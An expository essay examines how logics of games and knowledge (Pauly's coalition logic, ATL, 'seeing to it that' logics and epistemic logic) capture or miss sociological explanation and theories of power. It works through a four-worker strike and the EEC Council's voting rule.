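# Logics of games and knowledge in social theory: what they capture and what they leave out of sociological explanation

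## Games, formal languages and sociological explanation

Logics of games and knowledge are formal languages for describing what people can bring about, alone or together, and what each of them knows about the others. Logicians, computer scientists and game theorists developed them mainly for purposes such as proving theorems about games or checking that software does what its designers intended. Social theorists also study strategies, alliances, votes and shared information, which raises the question of how much sociology can be done in these languages. The computer scientist Gabriel Istrate (2021) argued in *Models we Can Trust* that the available logics serve social scientists poorly, and that sociologists need languages that can express sociological theory at large, not only its game-theoretic side. To judge that claim, we need some idea of what sociologists expect from an explanation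 and what a logic is.

### Coleman's diagram

Sociologists collect much of their data from individuals, by interview or survey, but they hope to explain events at the level of whole groups, such as a revolution, a panic or the rise of an economic system. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), James Coleman connected the two levels with a small diagram that has become one of the best-known in the discipline. His main example was Max Weber's thesis that Protestantism helped capitalism to grow.

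```
Protestant doctrine   ───────────▶  capitalist organisation
        │                                    ▲
        ▼                                    │
values of individuals ───────────▶  their economic conduct
```

The top arrow is the claim about societies. Coleman thought it weak on its own, because there are few societies to compare, and the ones that turned capitalist fastest differed from the rest in many ways besides religion. So he added a route through individuals. The downward arrow runs from Protestant doctrine to the values it generates in its adherents. The bottom arrow runs from those values to an attitude to economic life in which people treat work as a duty and give little weight to tradition. The upward arrow runs from the conduct of many such people to the capitalist economy it helps bring about.

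Coleman complained that Weber's analysis is "almost totally silent" on the upward arrow. It leaves unclear whose conduct matters (that of future workers, future entrepreneurs or both), how the positions in a capitalist enterprise come into being, and what moves people to fill them. Having many diligent individuals is not enough to create a firm. Coleman made the same complaint about theories that derive revolutions from frustration, since a revolution takes organisation as well as many angry people.

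In *Understanding the Coleman boat* (the nickname comes from the diagram's shape), Petri Ylikoski (2021) rejects several of the many readings of the diagram. Using it does not commit anyone to the view that only individuals are real, or that they always act rationally, and the actors at the bottom can be firms or unions. Ylikoski interprets each arrow as a claim about what makes a difference, meaning that changing the thing at the tail changes the thing at the head. For example, parliament amends the law on parental leave, workers gain new opportunities to look after small children, and the number of hours they work in a year changes.

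Ylikoski also thinks that the picture lacks an arrow, so he adds a feedback arrow from what people do back to the circumstances in which they choose. People's actions change the situation in which others act next, often several times before any large-scale result appears. His example, from a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the magazine US News's ranking of American law schools. Applicants used the ranking because it simplified a complicated choice. Most deans had thought it incompetent and harmful, but they had to care about it once applicants relied on it. Employers began to use it as well, so a school's rank became part of the market value of its degree, and the pressure on deans grew again. Curricula, admissions and budgets eventually changed.

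Coleman thought of the arrows that go down and up as the rules of a game, like the simulation games that teachers use in class. Each role gives a player goals, some rules fix which moves are allowed, and others fix how a player's move affects everybody else. The players supply the reasons for acting, and the rules turn their separate acts into a joint result. If that is right, game theory and its logics look like the obvious tools. Ylikoski is doubtful, because Coleman never spelled out the rules even for his own examples and the metaphor does little to supply what Weber left out. Coleman's list of the ways in which actions combine includes votes, where an explicit decision rule turns ballots into a result, but also social norms, which groups establish "through some poorly understood process".

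### Laws, associations and mechanisms

Many sociologists now hold that a good explanation of a causal link describes a mechanism. Peter Hedström (2005) defines a *social mechanism* as a constellation of entities and activities, linked in such a way that they regularly bring about a particular type of outcome. Most rival definitions share this core. A standard example is Mark Granovetter's threshold model of collective behaviour, in which people join an action once enough others have, so each wave of joiners can prompt the next.

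Hedström's definition is easiest to understand against the two kinds of explanation it was meant to improve on. One is the *covering law*, which the philosopher Carl Hempel made famous in the 1940s and which, according to *Deconstructing Explanation by Mechanism*, remained the standard conception of causal explanation in sociology. On this view, we explain an event by deducing a statement of it from a general law and the initial conditions. But a deduction can be sound and still explain nothing. Tranow, Beckers and Becker (2016), in *Explaining and Understanding by Answering 'Why' and 'How' Questions*, repeat a well-known counterexample. No one who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant; Peter regularly takes them; therefore Peter does not become pregnant. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the pills are not the reason Peter does not become pregnant.

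The other is the statistical association, such as the survey finding that people of lower socioeconomic status have poorer health. The finding is useful, but as Tranow and colleagues point out, it leaves open why this is so, which has to be explained through what people do and how they affect one another. A description of a mechanism has to fill that gap by naming the parts and showing what they do and how they fit together. It should also help answer what-if questions. According to Ylikoski's *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms* (2012), an entity belongs in the explanation only if its absence, or some change in it, would have made a difference to the outcome.

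A mechanism often explains a *stylized fact*, a broad, robust regularity that social scientists expect a model to reproduce. The economist Nicholas Kaldor coined the term in 1961. He argued that because economic statistics are full of snags, theorists should be free to start from broad tendencies and ignore individual detail. One of his stylized facts was that labour and capital each take a roughly constant share of national income over long periods. Daniel Hirschman (2016), in *Stylized Facts in the Social Sciences*, defines such facts as "simple empirical regularities in need of explanation" and gives the example that democracies rarely go to war with each other. He stresses that whoever puts one forward is also judging what deserves study. Istrate cares most about robustness and does not count a regularity that vanishes when one alters the model slightly.

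### Four workers and a production line

In game theory, a *game form* consists of the players, the actions available to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions. A *game* is a game form together with the players' preferences among the outcomes.

Suppose four workers, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, can each walk out or stay, and the production line stops if at least three walk out. They choose at the same moment, without seeing one another's choices. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of choices. The line stops in five of them (four in which exactly three workers walk out, and one in which all four do) and keeps running in the other eleven. The workers, their options and the outcome of each combination make up a complete game form.

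Each worker is willing to walk out only if the total, counting himself or herself, reaches three. This number is the worker's *threshold*. So Ann would rather walk out if at least two of the others do, and would rather stay if fewer do. It also takes three workers to stop the line, but that number is a fact about production and belongs to the game form, while the threshold belongs to the workers' preferences, so either could change without the other.

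Two of the sixteen combinations are stable: either all four workers walk out or nobody does. Game theorists call each of these a *Nash equilibrium*, because no worker would do better by switching alone. If exactly three are out, the fourth wants to join them, and if only one or two are out, they want to go back in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019) discusses a two-player relative of this situation, the Stag Hunt. A player who hunts hare gets 1 whatever the other does. If both hunt stag, they get 2 each, but a player who hunts stag alone gets 0. This game also has two stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other, and perhaps on whether they can talk beforehand.

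Changing the preferences on the same game form gives a different game. Suppose the line, the workers' options and the count of sixteen stay the same, but each worker would rather stay at the machine whenever three colleagues are already stopping the line. Then the stable outcomes are no walkout and a walkout of exactly three, with one worker free-riding.

### What a logic is

A logic of this kind starts with a language, which consists of basic statements, such as "Ann walks out" or "the line stops", and symbols, such as "not", "and" and "or", for building longer formulas out of them. A model is a collection of *possible worlds*, each a complete way things might be as far as the facts in the model go, together with relations that connect some worlds to others. Rules then determine whether each formula is true at each world. In the strike, the sixteen combinations can serve as the worlds, and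 "the line stops" is true at five of them.

These logics are useful for social matters because of the *modal operator*, a symbol placed in front of a formula to make a new formula whose truth at one world depends on what is true at others. The operator for knowledge is K, with a label for the person. The textbook chapter *Completeness and Complexity* gives the usual rule, that an agent knows φ at a world exactly if φ is true at every world that the agent's relation connects to it. Informally, those are the worlds that the agent cannot rule out. Suppose Ann has walked out and has not seen what the others did. She cannot tell apart the eight worlds that share her choice, and the line stops in only four of them. So "Ann knows that the line stops" is false at all eight, including the four where it does stop.

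The same device works for actions. Suppose the worlds are positions in a game in which player A moves and then player E replies. The formula [move A]⟨move E⟩ *E wins* is true at the start if E has a winning strategy, meaning that for every move by A, E has some reply that wins. An operator for "eventually" can describe a process that unfolds over time, and Istrate uses one to express the toy stylized fact that every individual in a population eventually reaches a certain state.

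*Model checking* uses an algorithm to test whether a formula is true in one given model, for example whether E can win a particular game. A formula is *valid* if it is true at every world of every model in the class under study, and showing this takes a proof. "Ann knows that the line either stops or does not" is valid, but "Ann either knows that the line stops or knows that it does not" is not, because in the strike example it is false at all sixteen worlds while nobody has seen anyone else's choice.

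One can prove general results about games without examining any particular game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a game in which player A moves, player E replies, and exactly one of them must win. By the law of excluded middle, either E has a winning reply to every move by A, or A has some move to which E has no winning reply. In the second case, that move wins for A. One of the players therefore has a winning strategy in every such game, which is a small instance of a theorem by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Istrate, who has computer simulations in mind, has less use for such deductions. He says that one can simply run the simulation to see whether a fact comes true, and that what matters is an efficient way to recognise the fact when it does.

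A claim can be proved or checked only if it can be written down. The *expressiveness* of a language is the range of differences between situations that can be stated in it. Consider two procedures, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by which Ann and Ben might choose one of three films, p, q and r. In the first, Ann either picks p or lets Ben choose between q and r. In the second, Ben narrows the list to p and q or to p and r, and Ann picks from what remains. The moves differ, since Ann can face a choice between p and q only in the second procedure. But each player has the same control over the result in both. Ann can get p or prevent it, and Ben can keep out q or keep out r, but no more. A language with operators for single moves has formulas that distinguish the procedures, while a language that covers only what each player can secure has none.

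If a formal language has one basic statement for each worker, a formula can express "at least three of these four walk out" by listing the combinations. But no single formula of this kind can express "three quarters of the workforce walk out" for workforces of every size, because each formula can name only a finite number of workers.

If the strike began with a wage cut, the downward arrow in Coleman's diagram runs from the cut to four people who are each willing to walk out if enough others do. The bottom arrow runs from that willingness, and from what they expect of one another, to their leaving or staying. The upward arrow runs from their choices to a stopped line, and perhaps in time to a union or a habit of striking that spreads to other workplaces. Ylikoski's feedback arrow runs from this month's walkout to next month's thresholds. Which of these arrows can be stated in a logic of games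 or of knowledge?

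## Coalition logic and theories of power

Coalition logic is a formal language for describing how people's separate choices produce a joint result, as when three of the four workers walk out and the line stops. This step is the upward arrow in Coleman's diagram. The logician Marc Pauly developed coalition logic in his doctoral thesis, *Logic for Social Software* (2001), as part of a project to analyse voting rules, ways of sharing a cake and other social procedures with the methods computer scientists use on programs. Because the logic describes what groups can bring about, it also looks like a theory of power, and sociologists and political scientists have their own theories of power.

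### From choices to effectivity

The models are *game frames*, which Pauly (2002) builds in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* by attaching a game form to every state. At each state, all the players act simultaneously, and their combined actions lead to a next state with its own game form. The strike has a starting state and sixteen possible next states, one for each combination of choices.

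A *coalition* is any set of players, whether or not they have agreed to act together. Even the empty set counts, and so does the set of all players, the *grand coalition*. A coalition is *effective* for a set of states if its members have a joint action that keeps the next state inside that set whatever the others do. In symbols, with X for the set of states and E(C) for all the sets for which coalition C is effective:

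A set of outcomes X is in E(C) if and only if the coalition C has a joint action that guarantees an outcome in X, whatever the others do.

The function E is an *effectivity function*, which game theorists introduced around 1982 to study voting in committees. The order of "there is" and "for every" matters. In rock-paper-scissors, for every choice of yours there is a choice of mine that beats it, but I am not effective for winning, because there is no choice of mine that beats all of yours.

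Pauly's new symbol is the operator [C]. The formula [C]φ is true at a state if C is effective there for the set of states at which φ is true. In plain words, C can make φ true in one step. The strike gives these results:

| Size of coalition | Can stop the line | Can keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | no | no |
| Two | no | yes |
| Three or four | yes | yes |

Any two workers can keep the line running by staying, since at most two people are then out. They cannot stop it by leaving, because the other two may stay. Any three workers can either keep the line running or stop it.

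The coalition operator differs from the K of epistemic logic in how it treats conjunction. If Ann knows φ and knows ψ, she knows both together. But a coalition that can bring about φ and can bring about ψ may be unable to bring about both, because each may require a different joint action. Ann, Ben and Cara, for example, can stop the line or keep it running, but they cannot do both at once.

### Pauly's five axioms

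In the axioms, C and D are coalitions, N is the grand coalition and ∅ is the empty coalition. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ⊤ for a statement that is always true.

- **¬[C]⊥.** No coalition can force a contradiction.
- **[C]⊤.** Every coalition can force what is true in any case.
- **¬[∅]¬φ → [N]φ.** What the empty coalition cannot prevent, everyone together can bring about.
- **[C](φ ∧ ψ) → [C]φ.** A coalition that can force two things at once can force one of them (*monotonicity*).
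- **([C]φ ∧ [D]ψ) → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ), if C and D share no member.** Separate coalitions can pool their powers (*superadditivity*).

The third axiom sounds odd because the empty coalition has no actions to choose. But that is why [∅]φ is true only if φ results from every combination of actions. If it is false that every combination keeps the line running, then at least one combination stops it, and all the workers together can choose that combination.

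Superadditivity applies only to coalitions with no members in common. Ann, Ben and Cara can stop the line, and Cara and Dan can keep it running. Without this restriction, superadditivity would imply that all four workers together could make the line stop and run at the same time, which would require Cara to both stop work and keep working. For separate coalitions, the axioms imply that if Ann and Ben can force φ, Cara and Dan cannot force ¬φ. Otherwise the four together could force a contradiction, which the first axiom excludes.

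Pauly proved that these axioms, with two simple rules of inference, are complete, meaning that every formula valid on game frames can be derived from them. He also showed that the *satisfiability* problem, deciding whether a given formula can be true anywhere, is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, and it is as hard as any problem that can be solved within such a limit. Pauly traces the difficulty to coalitions. If players could not combine their strategies, the problem would be NP-complete, which most computer scientists expect to be easier.

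Satisfiability matters in designing a procedure, because no procedure can meet a specification that no model satisfies. Suppose the four workers want a rule under which Ann and Ben can call a strike on their own, while Cara and Dan can prevent one on their own. The formula is [Ann, Ben] *strike* ∧ [Cara, Dan] ¬*strike*, which is unsatisfiable by the argument about separate coalitions, so no such rule exists.

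One of Pauly's results was wrong. An effectivity function is *playable* if it obeys the five principles behind the axioms. Every game form produces a playable function, and Pauly thought he had proved the converse, that every playable function comes from some game form. *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* (Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, 2013) gives a counterexample with one player and the natural numbers as outcomes. The player can force the outcome into any infinite set of numbers but into no finite set, and the empty coalition is effective for every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. This function obeys all five principles, but no game form produces it. In a game form with one player, each action leads to a single number, so the player can force the outcome into a set with one member.

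The repaired notion, *true playability*, also requires that if the grand coalition can force the outcome into a set, it can force some particular member of that set. When there are finitely many outcomes, as in a strike or a vote, every playable function already meets this requirement. The axioms need no change, because the same formulas are valid with or without it. Coalition logic therefore cannot express the difference between playability and true playability, and Goranko and colleagues had to extend the language to do so.

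### Luxembourg's vote

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) uses a historical voting rule as its main example. Under the Treaty of Rome, from 1958 to 1973, the Council of the European Economic Community had six members. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. An act proposed by the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes, while any other act needed 12 votes from at least four states.

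Luxembourg had no influence over acts of the first sort. It could turn a losing coalition into a winning one only by joining states with exactly 11 votes between them, and no group of the other states has 11 votes because all their weights are even. In coalition logic, the formula [C ∪ {Luxembourg}] *pass* ↔ [C] *pass* is therefore true for every coalition C.

Under the stricter rule, France, Germany and Italy have the required 12 votes but need a fourth state. If Luxembourg joins them, the act passes. This is the only coalition in which Luxembourg's vote is decisive, because any other three states have at most 10 votes. Luxembourg gained its influence from the four-state requirement, though Belgium or the Netherlands could also have been the fourth state.

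The encyclopedia treats every coalition with fewer than 12 votes as unable to rule out any result, but some of them can block an act. If France and Germany vote against an act, the remaining four states have only nine votes and cannot pass it. France and Germany can therefore block an act but cannot pass one on their own, so [France, Germany] ¬*pass* is true and [France, Germany] *pass* is false.

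Coalition logic gives the test for a powerless member the same form for any procedure. Adding six small numbers doesn't require a modal logic, but a model checker can run the test on procedures with several stages, where the arithmetic is harder to see. Pauly's thesis applies the logic in this way to the German parliament's choice between Bonn and Berlin.

### Repeated play and actual conduct

The operator of coalition logic expresses what a group can bring about in one step, and nesting it extends this to any fixed number of steps. Suppose the four workers play the same game every week, but their strike fund lasts only two weeks, after which nobody can afford to walk out. If C is the group of Ann, Ben and Cara, then [C][C] *stopped* is true at the start and [C][C][C] *stopped* is false.

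Formulas that cover a fixed number of steps cannot express "for as long as they like" or "sooner or later". The computer scientists Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman devised *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) to express such claims. Its formulas concern strategies, which are plans for what each member of a coalition will do at every later position, and its operators include "always" and "until". If the fund never ran out, any three workers could keep the line stopped for ever, which ATL can express with "always". Pauly's thesis contains a related operator, [C*]φ, which means that coalition C can bring about φ at some time in the future.

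Because each state has its own game form, these logics can describe part of Ylikoski's feedback arrow. A successful walkout might lead to a state in which the firm recognises a union and two workers are enough to stop the line. Such a model can represent this change in people's options, but not a change in how willing they are to use them, because game forms don't include willingness.

Coalition logic and ATL concern what a coalition can do, while the *"seeing to it that"* logics, which Nuel Belnap and other philosophers of action developed, concern what people actually do. In these models time branches towards the future, and each choice closes off some branches. Ann sees to it that φ if φ is true on every branch that her actual choice leaves open. Many versions also require that φ was not inevitable. If Ann, Ben and Cara walk out and Dan stays, the three together see to it that the line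 stops, and no smaller group does. If all four walk out, each of the four possible trios sees to it that the line stops, although no trio was indispensable. If everybody stays, nobody sees to it that the line stops, although [Ann, Ben, Cara] *stopped* was true when they chose.

### Weber's chance and Dahl's influence

Parietti's *On the Concept of Power* calls power "the modal concept of politics". If he is right that power belongs with possibility and necessity, a modal logic ought to suit it. Max Weber defines power as the chance of a person or group to realise their will in a social action "even against the resistance of others". Who Rules America's *Studying power* quotes this definition as one that sociologists highly favour. It resembles [C]φ, because the clause "whatever the others do" in the definition of effectivity is a strict version of Weber's condition about resistance.

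Coalition logic's concept of power is stricter than Weber's, because Weber wrote of a chance and [C]φ requires that C can guarantee φ. Suppose Ann and Ben walk out, and Cara and Dan will each join them with a probability of nine in ten, independently. If one more person is enough to stop the line, it stops with a probability of 99 per cent. But [Ann, Ben] *stopped* is false, just as it would be if Cara and Dan were sure to stay, because both could stay, even if everyone knows that this is very unlikely.

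The formula is also too generous in another respect. If φ will come about on every combination of actions, [∅]φ is true, and by superadditivity [Ann]φ is true as well. By this test, Ann can bring about the next sunrise. *Power and luck* (Lukes and Haglund) discusses the suggestion that theorists of power need a separate concept of luck for those who get what they want without trying. A rival factory that profits from the strike is lucky in this sense, and coalition logic classifies it correctly, since the rival cannot force anything. The sunrise is easy to exclude within the language by requiring both [C]φ and ¬[∅]φ, so that C can force φ and φ is not inevitable.

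Coalition logic is a worse match for Robert Dahl's idea of power, which concerns influence over a particular person. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl started from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He proposed to measure this power as the difference between two probabilities. If the probability that Ben walks out is 0.8 without a threat and 0.3 once the manager has threatened to dismiss strikers, the threat has changed that probability by 0.5.

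If the manager joins the game frame as a fifth player, she moves first and Ben chooses next. If she locks Ben out of the building, he has no choice left, and the formula [manager][∅] *Ben is out* expresses this. If she threatens him to make him stay, he can still walk out, so she has not forced him, and formulas about what players can force do not distinguish an effective threat from an empty one. Whether the threat works depends on what Ben wants, which a game form omits. Much of the power that interests political scientists is of this kind, where people obey although they could refuse.

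Wang (2026) points out in *A Logic of Inability* that a coalition may be able to ensure a result and still not choose the action that would do so. Recording who exercised power over whom therefore requires something like the "seeing to it that" operator, and Dahl's definition of power also requires a comparison with what the other person would otherwise have done. [C]φ also does not require that the coalition's members know which joint action works or can agree on it.

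### Agendas and desires

Steven Lukes's three-dimensional account of power starts with who prevails when people make decisions they openly disagree about. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had objected in 1962 that looking only at such decisions ignores much of what the powerful do. In a passage that reappears in *Lukes on power* (2010), they attribute power to whoever, consciously or not, "creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts".

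Some forms of agenda control are easy to express in coalition logic. Suppose that Dan is the shop steward and nobody can walk out unless he calls a ballot. Then [Dan]¬[N] *stopped* is true at the start, meaning that Dan can bring about a state in which even all four workers together cannot stop the line. The formula captures both the barrier and who can create it, provided that the model includes the stage at which Dan does so.

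Bachrach and Baratz worried most about conflicts that never reach such a stage. Decades of discouragement could leave the workers unaware that a strike is possible, and a modeller who interviews them may then list staying as their only action. In that model [∅] *running* is true, so the line runs whatever anybody does, and no formula identifies who caused the limits on their choice. Both results follow from the modeller's list of actions. A better list would repair the model, but writing it requires knowledge from history and fieldwork.

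Lukes went further, asking whether it is not "the supreme exercise of power" to make other people have the desires you want them to have (quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension*, 2013). Suppose management convinces Ann, Ben and Cara that striking is a betrayal, and none of them will now walk out on any terms. The only stable outcome left is that everyone stays. But the table of who can force what has not changed, and any three workers can still stop the line.

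The formula [manager] *Ann is unwilling*, which records a desire as a fact about a state, might well be true. But the semantics of coalition logic does not link Ann's unwillingness to her staying, because at the next state the operator again ranges over every action she has. Logicians can supply part of the link by adding operators for preferences, as the encyclopedia does to describe outcomes that no coalition is both able and willing to overturn.

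According to Lukes, people exercise power over somebody when their influence on that person goes against his or her interests. If management has shaped what Ann wants, her interests and her preferences may differ, and a model with one ranking per person cannot represent both. A logician could give each person two rankings, but somebody would still have to decide what Ann's real interests are. Critics of Lukes have doubted that social scientists can do this without substituting their own values.

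Even stable outcomes are beyond the original language. Coalition logic has no names for actions, so it cannot express that Ann would do no better by switching while the others stick to what they are doing. Catta, Galimullin and Murano (2025), in *First-Order Coalition Logic*, add names for actions and quantifiers over them. If each player i has a goal ψᵢ that is either met or not, a Nash equilibrium exists if the following is true:

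∃x₁…xₙ ⋀ᵢ (∃yᵢ((x₁,…,yᵢ,…,xₙ))ψᵢ → ((x₁,…,xₙ))ψᵢ)

Here ((x₁,…,xₙ))ψ means that ψ is true after the players perform the actions x₁ to xₙ. The formula is true if there are actions x₁ to xₙ such that no player who misses his or her goal could reach it by switching alone. If each worker's goal in the strike is to act as his or her threshold of three requires, the formula is true, because the actions in either of the two familiar equilibria meet this condition.

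The new language also distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. Suppose two friends meet if they go to the same one of two cafés, and two campers get their dinner if one fetches water while the other lights the fire. In each case the pair can succeed together but neither person can guarantee success or failure alone, so coalition logic treats the two cases alike. The formula ∃x((x, x)) *success* means that some action succeeds if both perform it, which is true of the friends and false of the campers. The drawback of this expressiveness is that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of the logic, whether it is satisfiable. Catta and colleagues prove this and also give a complete set of axioms.

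### Inability and degrees of power

Logicians have studied powerlessness less than power. Wang gives it its own operator, defined as ¬[C]φ, and works out its laws. If a group is unable to ensure something, so is every subgroup. Two groups that are each unable to reach a goal may be able to reach it together. Wang's examples of why inability matters range from voting rules that nobody can manipulate to the containment of AI systems. As Wang acknowledges, the operator doesn't let one express anything new. Its purpose is to make such patterns easier to see.

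One of the patterns corrects a common mistake by showing that when one side cannot ensure a result, its opponents may still be unable to prevent it. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and neither can ensure that the coins match or that they differ. This cannot happen in the strike, where any coalition that cannot stop the line has at most two members, so at least two workers are outside it and can keep the line running. Nor can it happen in any single vote with a fixed list of winning coalitions. Someone who studied power only through such votes might conclude that whenever one side cannot ensure a result, the other can prevent it.

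A second paper, *Beyond Ability* (Wang 2026), distinguishes four positions that a coalition can have towards φ: it can force both φ and its opposite, only φ, only the opposite, or neither. Three workers have full control over whether the line stops, two can only keep it running, and one has what Wang calls *full inability*. The classification helps tell a veto from real helplessness, but it does not detect Luxembourg's special position. Acting alone, France can neither pass a Commission proposal nor block it, since the other five states have 13 votes, so it falls into the same class as Luxembourg. Seeing the difference requires comparing what many coalitions can do with and without each state.

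That comparison leads to numbers. Count the winning coalitions that would lose if a given state left:

| State | 12 votes suffice | Four states also required |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 10 each | 9 each |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 6 each | 7 each |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |

Voting theorists base the Banzhaf power index on such counts. For six known states, a very long formula of coalition logic could express that France is decisive in exactly ten coalitions by listing every case. But the language has no terms for numbers, so no formula can express "France has more power than Belgium" in a form that applies to any council.

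*Quantified coalition logic*, an earlier variant, shortens formulas by allowing statements of the form "some coalition with property P can force φ". A workforce of forty contains about 131 billion sets of twenty-one workers, so a formula that lists them all is too long to use. Catta and colleagues note that the variant is exponentially more compact than Pauly's language but no more expressive.

*Łukasiewicz logic* provides another way to obtain degrees, because it allows statements to have truth values between 0 and 1. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) applies it to the powers of coalitions. A coalition's power over φ can then be defined as the highest value of φ that it can guarantee. If each worker who leaves cuts output by a quarter, Ann and Ben can leave and guarantee that "the line is stopped" has a value of at least 0.5. This measures how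 much of a result a coalition can secure, whereas Weber is concerned with the chance of securing it.

Coleman measured power in another way. In *Foundations of Social Theory*, actors control resources and have interests in them. An actor's power is the total value of the resources they control, and a resource's value depends on how strongly powerful actors are interested in it. Power and value therefore depend on each other, so one solves for them together.

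Suppose that Ann controls the shift rota and Ben controls overtime. Ann's interest is divided equally between the two, while Ben's is 80 per cent in the rota and 20 per cent in overtime. In Coleman's model, Ann's share of total power, r, equals the value of the rota, so r = 0.5r + 0.8(1 − r), which gives r = 8/13, or about 62 per cent. If Ben comes to care equally about both, Ann's share falls to 50 per cent, although neither of them has gained or lost an option. [C]φ therefore cannot represent Coleman's concept of power, because a coalition's effectivity does not change with what other people want.

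### When one person's options depend on another's

Pauly's game frames assume that any action available to Ann can be performed together with any action available to Ben. The axiom of superadditivity reflects this assumption, which logicians call the *independence of agents*. It is weaker than it sounds, because it holds even when family ties, solidarity or imitation make it almost certain that Ben will follow Ann, as long as he could do otherwise.

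It fails when one person's options depend on what another person does. *A minimal coalition logic* (Li and Ju 2024) describes two people in a room with one chair. Either can sit, but not both. Similar cases are common in social life. Two candidates cannot both take the same job, and nobody can sell a house without a buyer.

Li and Ju reject the reply that each person can always *try* to sit and that trying is the real action. They object that every action would then count as available, and "they cannot sit at the same time" would no longer describe any limit on the two. They add that the outcome is not settled if both try, which conflicts with another assumption in Pauly's models, that the actions of all players fix a unique outcome. They reject this assumption, *determinism*, too. If somebody tilts a table with a vase on it, the vase may or may not fall. A modeller can treat nature as an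 extra player who decides, but Li and Ju find it strange to think that nature does something when a vase thrown from a window breaks.

The third assumption they question is *seriality*, the requirement that everyone always has an available action. They question it because games, firms and marriages end, but they grant that a model can represent the end as a state in which the players do nothing forever.

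Their minimal coalition logic drops all three assumptions, along with three axioms from an equivalent version of Pauly's system. The remaining principles are that no coalition can force a contradiction, that a coalition can force whatever any smaller coalition within it can force, and that a coalition which can force something can also force its consequences. The principle that all the players together can either make φ true or make it false is no longer valid. In the strike, if the firm's reserve generator might or might not start, even a full walkout would not settle whether the line stops.

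Keeping or dropping each assumption separately gives eight logics. Chen and Ju (2025), in *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics*, show that each of the eight also has several other kinds of model with the same valid formulas. In one kind, the possible results of each individual's action determine the results of every joint action. This bears on the old question of whether a group's power reduces to the powers of its members. In the strike example, the answer depends on how outcomes are described. If outcomes record who has walked out, we can find the result of a joint action by keeping only the outcomes that every member's action leaves open. If outcomes record only "stopped" or "running", each worker's walkout leaves both open, so the same method leaves both open when all four walk out, although together they certainly stop the line.

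*The Lattice of Coalition Logics Between MCL and CL* (Wang and Dou 2026) shows that infinitely many logics besides these eight lie between the minimal system and Pauly's. They include three infinite families of logics that fall just short of Pauly's, with no other logic between any of them and his. Independence fails in one family, determinism in another, and both in the third. So there is no single natural way to weaken Pauly's assumptions slightly, and which of them hold in a given workplace or parliament is an empirical question.

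Dropping independence also changes what it means to have an ability. If there is only one chair, Ann can ensure that she is sitting by taking it, and Ben can ensure that she is not by taking it himself. In the minimal logic, [Ann] *Ann sits* and [Ben] ¬*Ann sits* are therefore both true at the same state, which Pauly's axioms forbid. The phrase "whatever the others do" now covers only what the others can do once Ann is in the chair, so it excludes Ben taking it first. The minimal logic describes the one-chair case more accurately than Pauly's, but its [C]φ no longer means that a coalition can prevail against resistance, which was the part of Weber's definition that the original operator captured best.

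## Knowledge and belief in games, and the social patterns built on them

In coalition logic, any three of the four workers can stop the line, even if they have never spoken and none of them knows that the others are willing. People who could act together often don't, because they are unsure of one another. *Epistemic logic*, a formal language for who knows or believes what, can represent this uncertainty. Epistemic logic arose in the 1960s, and logics of how knowledge changes followed in the late 1980s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*.

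### Private and common knowledge

As in the strike example, people know whatever is true at every world they cannot rule out. In the usual models, each person's links divide the worlds into separate groups, or *cells*, and the worlds a person cannot rule out are those in the same cell as the actual one. Three laws follow. Whatever people know is true, because the actual world is in the cell. People who know something know that they know it, and people who don't know something know that they don't, because a person knows the same things at every world in a cell.

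Belief is weaker than knowledge because the worlds a person considers possible need not include the actual one, so beliefs can be false. Game theorists usually add probabilities, so that Ann can believe to degree 0.9 that Ben will walk out.

Knowledge operators can be nested. Suppose the firm tells Ann and Ben about a wage cut in private letters. Each knows about the cut, but K_Ann K_Ben *cut* is false, because Ann cannot rule out a world in which Ben got no letter. If a manager tells them both at a meeting, Ann knows, Ann knows that Ben knows, Ann knows that Ben knows that she knows, and so on without end. The cut is then *common knowledge*. In Good Authority's *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, the political scientist Michael Chwe credits the concept to the philosopher David Lewis and the sociologist Morris Friedell, who both wrote in 1969.

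The definition is an infinite list, but it has a short test: φ is common knowledge if it is true at every world you can reach from the actual world by following one or more links, each of which can be anybody's. A chain of two links corresponds to "Ann knows that Ben knows", and longer chains correspond to deeper nesting.

Some events therefore create common knowledge at once. A set of worlds is *self-evident* if, whenever the actual world is in the set, everyone knows that it is. No link leads out of such a set, so anything true throughout it is common knowledge there. The meeting is an example, because nobody can attend it without knowing that it is taking place and who else is present.

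### Knowing that a plan exists and knowing which it is

Having the power to do something differs from knowing how to do it. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao 2017) describes a traveller at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. She has a strategy for reaching prosperity, because one of the roads goes there, and she knows that she has one, but she doesn't know which road it is. If a is the traveller and p is reaching prosperity, then S_a p (she has a strategy for p) and K_a S_a p (she knows that she has one) are true, but H_a p (she knows how to achieve p) is false.

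The two formulas differ in the order of their quantifiers. K_a S_a p requires some road to prosperity in every state the traveller cannot rule out, possibly a different road in each, while H_a p requires a single road that leads to prosperity in all of those states. If the factory had two production lines and only one of them mattered to management, Ann, Ben and Cara could know that they were able to stop that line without knowing which one it was.

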